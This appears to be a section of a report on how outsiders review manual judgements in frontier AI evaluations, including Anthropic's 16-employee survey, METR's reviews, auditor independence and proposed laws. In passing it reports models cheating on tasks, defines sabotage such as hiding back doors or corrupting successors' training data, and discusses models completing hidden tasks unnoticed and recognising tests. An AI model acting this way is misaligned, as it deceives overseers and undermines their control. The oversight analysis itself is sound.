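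| 7. Review from outside | AAL-2 audit | An outside auditor reads the transcript and reaches a separate verdict | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues |

The team originally recorded Novak's dissent but not why Mensah's view prevailed. A clinical charter would have specified who decides when two readers disagree.

The team could also adopt a practice from clinical trials, where the main analysis usually includes every patient who entered the trial, even those who stopped taking the drug, because people who drop out may differ from those who stay. The team would then count task 63 as a pass or a failure in its main score and report the score without it separately. Excluding one run in 100 barely changes the score, but GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon rose more than sixfold when METR discarded the runs with cheating.

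It would be better for the outside auditor to ask for a list of all the exclusions and read every one than to rely on a random sample of runs. This is possible only if the team has kept such a list. An auditor who reads ten of the 100 runs at random has a 10% chance of seeing task 63. If the team had wrongly excluded five runs, the chance of seeing at least one of them would be about 42%.

Seven steps are too many for a decision that moves the score by less than half a percentage point. Task 63 might need only a signed record and a second reader. The ruling on the eight partly correct answers would warrant all seven steps because it determines whether the agent exceeds the limit.

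### Where the transfer may fail

Banks can compare predicted losses with actual losses, but there are few catastrophes to compare an AI risk estimate with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, calls this a fundamental challenge and contrasts it with flood insurance, where estimates can be tested against past floods. If a team puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 and none occurs, the team has learned very little about whether the true chance was one in 1,000.

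In response, the workshop paper proposes testing parts of the estimate, for example with uplift studies that give novice hackers full access to a model. Such a study tests whether the model helps novices, but it can't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do.

Many manual judgements can also be checked without waiting for a catastrophe. An expert can regrade an answer, and a forecast of a future model's score can be compared with the actual score. Schuett suggested that internal auditors make such forecasts to learn how well evaluation results generalise. For example, METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models in April 2026 was higher than either of the later estimates for GPT-5.4, although the comparison is rough because METR had changed many of its tasks in between. The objection is therefore much weaker against grades and exclusions than against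 the final judgement about catastrophe.

The speed of change in AI is another problem, because bank rules largely assume that a model stays stable between reviews (*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, 2026). Two months before US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, Sharma, who manages model risk at Citigroup, warned in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) that an AI system's behaviour can change substantially without anyone formally redeveloping it. He still considered independent validation and effective challenge sound, and wanted continuous monitoring alongside the periodic reviews.

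Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the facts behind them change. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release when it happens, and use software to watch for changes in daily behaviour. This works well for claims about a live product. Outdated conclusions are less of a problem for manual steps, because a transcript does not change after the run. An auditor can check in September whether someone graded a March run correctly, even if the result no longer describes the model that customers use.

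The shortage of qualified reviewers is harder to solve. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work under supervision. They also want to train academic researchers as auditors. Using recent employees and training academics would both enlarge the pool, but a former employee may still have friends on the team whose grades are under review.

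Having few clients could also threaten an AI auditor's independence. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. To stay within 10%, an auditor would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to pay for an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take other kinds of work. They also want to find ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

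Evaluators can reduce the shortage of experts by using them only for questions that need their expertise. A careful person with no training in biology can check that two people graded each answer separately, that the rule for judging the result was written before the result was known, and that the reported score matches the log. A biologist then needs to read only the answers the graders disagreed on and a random sample of those they agreed on, in case both graders made the same mistake.

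## Who reviews the judgement about risk, and what can the reviewer see?

In the last manual step of an evaluation, people decide whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold. They base this judgement on test scores, impressions from daily use, and arguments about what the model cannot yet do. A reviewer can check a grade against the transcript, but outsiders may see only the developer's published summary of a judgement about risk.

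The best-documented case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed the decision and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence was too weak to support it.

### How Anthropic reaches its judgements

Developers turn to staff opinion when models score near the top of a test, because the score no longer distinguishes a model just below a threshold from one well above it. Anthropic's November 2025 model report for Claude Opus 4.5 listed a staff survey among its tests of autonomy, alongside programming problems and two sets of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 reached the ceiling of most such tests, so the survey became the main evidence.

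For several later models, the argument was a comparison with a stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes overall that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contain similar arguments.

Relying on an earlier assessment of a stronger model saves work, and it is reasonable as long as Anthropic ranked the two models and judged the stronger one correctly. But a weaker model can still behave worse. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as very low, but higher than earlier Sonnet models'. It compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, so a reviewer checking the July decision on Opus 5 would also have to examine the June decision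 on Fable 5.

One of the June decisions was close. In its joint report on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it did not cross the threshold for new ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This admission is useful, but readers would also need to know what result would have changed the decision. Reed and colleagues could not find this kind of information in any of the three model reports they examined in 2025.

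### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic called its questionnaire the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools and harness. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

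Eleven people chose that answer. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three of the other five thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then sent the five direct messages. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them ended up at "unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic decided that this person had clearly been answering a different one.

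Anthropic's sabotage report gave the result as 0 of 16, and its February risk report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR considered the second statement inaccurate and proposed saying instead that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

In its March review of the sabotage report, METR wrote that all five people had changed their answers. It later discovered the missing answer only because Anthropic gave it details of the follow-up. Someone with only the published result could not have corrected the mistake.

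The questionnaire's answer scale is a bigger problem than the one miscounted answer. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would all have chosen "unlikely", even though a 45% chance would be alarming in this context. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also disliked a heading that referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", because this could lead staff towards lower answers.

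The follow-up had a bias similar to the one in FAR.AI's second reading of disputed labels. Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only make the result imply less risk. Someone who chose "unlikely" could also have misread the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by sending all 16 people the same written clarification and publishing their answers from before and after.

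The small number of respondents adds further uncertainty. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had sincerely answered "unlikely", about 17% of its staff could still have disagreed (the chance of getting 16 such answers would then be 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%). METR considered the sample size a minor problem and was more concerned that people are poor at judging how much AI affects their work, which it had learned from its own randomised trials with software developers. It was especially sceptical of employees' guesses about how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools.

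There is still a case for asking staff, who see the model fail at real research in ways that a test with a fixed answer key can miss. In the first round of this survey, five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer, which was a warning sign. Anthropic wrote that it expected assessments like this to become substantially more ambiguous. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for such decisions "is breaking down".

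METR's other main objection concerns the step from the survey to the conclusion, so a better survey would not have answered it. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the research, they would not have fully replaced the researchers, but AI progress could still speed up enormously. All 16 employees could therefore be right about full replacement while the danger from faster research was already growing.

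### An index rated by Anthropic's own models

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. The index could eventually supplement such surveys. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 an AI system does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

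Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no work at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Press accounts of the index mention no comparison with human ratings.

The comparison matters because raters must judge where "close direction" ends and "supervision" begins. Suppose 90% of the work is actually at AL3 or AL4, and raters mistake one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4. The true share at AL4 would then be about 19%, not 26%. The low figure for February is somewhat reassuring, because if a fifth of that month's work had been at AL3, the same error would have produced a figure of at least 2%. But this assumes that the raters and the records stayed much the same. If agents now write more of the records, they may describe their own part differently.

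A big advantage of the index over the survey is that someone else can repeat the ratings, which a reviewer can't do with an employee's hunch about the next three months. Two researchers could rate 200 of the same records, with extra examples from near the line between AL3 and AL4, without seeing the models' ratings.

A breakdown by kind of work would help too. Epoch AI has suggested sorting logs of AI use into categories such as writing code for experiments and choosing the next experiment. An increase from 0% to 26% would mean something different if nearly all of it came from routine code than if much of it came from choosing experiments. The breakdown would also show how close Anthropic was to the situation METR worried about, in which people only set the direction.

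People read very little of this activity, according to Anthropic's monitoring figures. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, to people. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time, so people could not read everything. A reviewer would mostly need to know how the system picks those 50 transcripts and what it misses.

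### What METR saw, disputed and changed

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports are the fullest public examples of outsiders checking a developer's judgement. METR had done a similar review in October 2025, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared drafts both with and without its redactions.

The first review of 2026 covered sabotage, meaning actions an AI model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a back door in code or corrupt its successors' training data. METR received the full report, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of an internal critique by another Anthropic team. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

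METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals. Models can often recognise an artificial test, so good behaviour in one may not carry over to real use. METR also pointed to misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different software and detection methods for the two models.

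Anthropic had not specified what kind of misbehaviour, or how much, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. METR listed this as a minor issue, but it lets staff see the test results first and then conclude that any misbehaviour was not serious enough to count. Deciding which runs to exclude after seeing the scores has the same effect.

METR got some of its most useful information from private correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then reduced its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, and said the model had probably done worse than the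 published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about hidden tasks, but slightly more inclined to suspect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues, and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version and keeps METR's two major disagreements, one about the tests for dangerous goals and the other about the report's reliance on a small staff survey to show that the model's abilities were limited.

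METR's second review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic supplied the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. METR sent a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. It expected Anthropic to clarify the missing answer and add the word "modest", which was in the survey question but not in the report's summary of the results.

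METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that allowed for these corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Keeping the original available is good practice for the same reason that drug laboratories must keep a corrected entry readable. The updated review's main findings include no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, and readers learn only in the appendix that METR had called the miscounted answer a significant issue.

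Both reviews relied on evidence from after the model's release. In March, METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In the second review, it concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the evidence in the report. A reviewer who has to reach a verdict before release would not have evidence from public use. Anthropic had published the sabotage report on 10 February, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a month before METR's March review appeared.

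METR has also begun to assess developers' internal use of AI more directly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this lets readers judge how much the redacted material matters.

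A second exercise ran from August to October 2026. METR has since proposed that developers work with it to produce evidence on internal incidents, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how far AI is speeding up research. Its list of model evaluations also includes a 22 September report on Claude Opus 5.5, produced in partnership with the developer. METR does not accept payment for this work, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to their models.

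### Assurances and permission to publish

METR has more control when it tests a model itself. It chooses the tasks, keeps the transcripts and decides which runs to mark as cheating. But it still depends on the developer for facts about how the company trained and uses the model.

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the assurances from OpenAI that its conclusion depended on, and said it had not independently verified them. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the forecast that time horizons would stay below 20 hours. If OpenAI had held back a much better harness, METR's estimate could have been too low even if every grade was correct.

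Some of these statements would be hard for an outsider to verify. METR looked for signs of suppressed abilities in the model's reasoning, but it would have needed access to OpenAI's internal research to confirm that the company had not withheld any techniques. Because METR lists the assurances, readers can at least see which parts of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

The other limit is on what the reviewer can publish. The table shows what METR could see in four of its projects and what control the developer had over the result.

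| METR's project | What METR could see | What it could not check fully | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report | The report without redactions, an internal critique and written answers | Results that Anthropic described only in correspondence | Review for sensitive information, and a general veto |
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research | The survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results | The follow-up conversations, which it saw only in summary | Review for sensitive information, and a general veto |
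| Evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Its own transcripts and the model's reasoning | OpenAI's assurances | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Its own transcripts, the model's raw reasoning and some internal incidents | OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | A legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information |

As far as METR's published accounts show, none of these projects gave it the complete transcripts, rubrics and exclusion records for a developer's own tests.

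These powers seem to have had little effect on the reviews that METR published. Anthropic's publication check led METR to rephrase one issue in the sabotage review and to redact nothing in the other review. METR reports that OpenAI's check of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did not change its conclusions or tone, and that both sides had informally understood the check to be about confidentiality. However, a review that a developer had blocked would not be among those published. Anthropic reduced that problem by letting METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared.

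METR acknowledges the limits of its independence. It warned that the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", but it also considers the evaluation an excellent step forward, because evaluators and developers can work out what to share without first setting up a formal oversight relationship. METR wants future agreements with Anthropic to restrict the publication check to redactions.

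### Should the developer choose the kind of review?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier AI, argues that the right kind of outside assessment depends on the circumstances. According to its report, an assessor can confirm the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum thinks a limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, but a model near or beyond one may also need testing by independent methods.

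This flexibility is practical because few organisations can do the work securely, full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and a developer may be unable to share some methods without revealing trade secrets. An expert in biological weapons would also add little to a review of a model that fails basic biology questions. The Forum sees outside assessment as adding to a developer's internal work, not replacing it.

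Confirmation can take several forms, and each would reveal something different about a manual step. To replicate a test, the assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rubric. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. To review the methods, the assessor needs the test design, the rubric and the statistical plan, but this review will not catch mistakes made while running the test. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the argument from the evidence to the conclusion, and may see how the developer meant to do the work rather than how it was done.

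The survey of 16 employees shows why the choice matters. An assessor who reviewed the questionnaire would probably have noticed that its lowest option covered every probability from 0% to 50%. One who checked only the published argument would have read that no participant thought the model had reached the threshold, with no reason to suspect that five had first answered differently. One who repeated the survey might have got different answers without learning what happened in the follow-up.

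Under the Forum's approach, the developer estimates how close a model is to a threshold, and that estimate helps determine how thorough the outside review is. If staff underrate a model, they may choose a light review for the model that most needs a thorough one. For example, whether GPT-5.6 Sol looked unremarkable or far ahead of its rivals depended on a ruling about cheating. It might be better to base the choice of review on the most worrying result that a reasonable scoring decision would give.

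Critics want outsiders to have more say. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal for audits came up in the previous section, do not think voluntary testing on the developer's terms is enough. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and argues that well-designed transparency rules could improve that evidence.

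A right to outside review also achieves nothing if nobody uses it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have asked for an external review of the August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the Trust had not done so and urges it to ask for one next time.

The case against stronger independence is that developers may share less with a reviewer they cannot control. Anthropic privately told METR about the failed scans and the flawed experiment, and might have been more guarded with an auditor who could publish everything. A reviewer could keep the developer's secrets and still be free to publish its own verdict, which is roughly the arrangement METR hopes for.

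### What laws and commitments would let a reviewer see

Developers gave all the access described so far under voluntary agreements. Several laws, bills and pledges would make outside review more regular, but they differ in how much they would help someone check a disputed run.

| Text | What it provides | Could a reviewer see transcripts, rubrics and exclusion decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions; signing is voluntary | A few transcripts for the regulator; rubrics and exclusions only by inference from general duties |
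| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Only if the audit extends to the evaluation work itself |
| California SB 813 | Certification of developers by approved private bodies, as introduced | Would depend on what each body demanded |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors, as introduced | Access would have to come from another law or a contract |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee; voluntary | Would depend on the agreement between company and auditor |

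The EU Code goes furthest on sharing transcripts. Developers who sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples would help the AI Office understand a test, but they are a poor way to find disputed runs. In the invented evaluation, the model is suspected of cheating in four of 100 runs, and five random transcripts would include at least one of those four about 19% of the time.

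The Code also calls for signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time. A developer can skip external testing if it shows that the new model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The first exception depends on the kind of comparison that Anthropic used for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. A developer's own judgement about risk could therefore determine whether an outsider tests the model, although the AI Office can question the reasoning.

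Illinois SB 315 would make review regular, but how much it helps with manual steps will depend on what the audits cover and when they happen. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own published policy could confirm that a staff survey took place without asking how many people changed their answers. Anthropic published model reports for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 between February and July 2026. An auditor who came once a year would have to review all five at once, and could check the grades only if the company had kept the transcripts and its records of excluded runs.

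The two California bills, both introduced in 2025, address other parts of the problem. SB 813 proposed letting developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and gain some protection from lawsuits in return. This would give developers a reason to accept scrutiny, but also to prefer the least demanding certifier. AB 1405 would require auditors to register before carrying out certain audits and let the public report misconduct. These rules could deter careless auditors, but registration would not give auditors access to transcripts.

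President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers more companies than METR's pilot did. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This structure resembles the arrangements that Schuett recommended, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could meet the auditor commitment by hiring an auditor to check its written procedures, without ever showing that auditor a graded answer.

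### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has promised an arrangement that could let reviewers see much more than any of these texts shows them. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, September 2026) reported that the company planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own employees. OpenAI pledged to match the commitment.

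With such access, an evaluator could read the original transcripts and each version of a rubric, and see which runs the team had dropped and when. For the survey, an evaluator could have spoken to the five dissenters, or read the direct messages sent to them instead of a summary. Embedded evaluators could also watch staff make a threshold decision, while an objection might still change the outcome.

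There seems to have been no public account since October of embedded evaluators working at either company, or of the terms on which they would publish. Those terms could matter as much as the access. An evaluator who sees everything but needs the developer's permission to disagree in public has less power than METR would have if it saw only a few documents but could publish without that permission. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they review may also come to think like them, so it would help to rotate evaluators and have more than one organisation examine the same decision.
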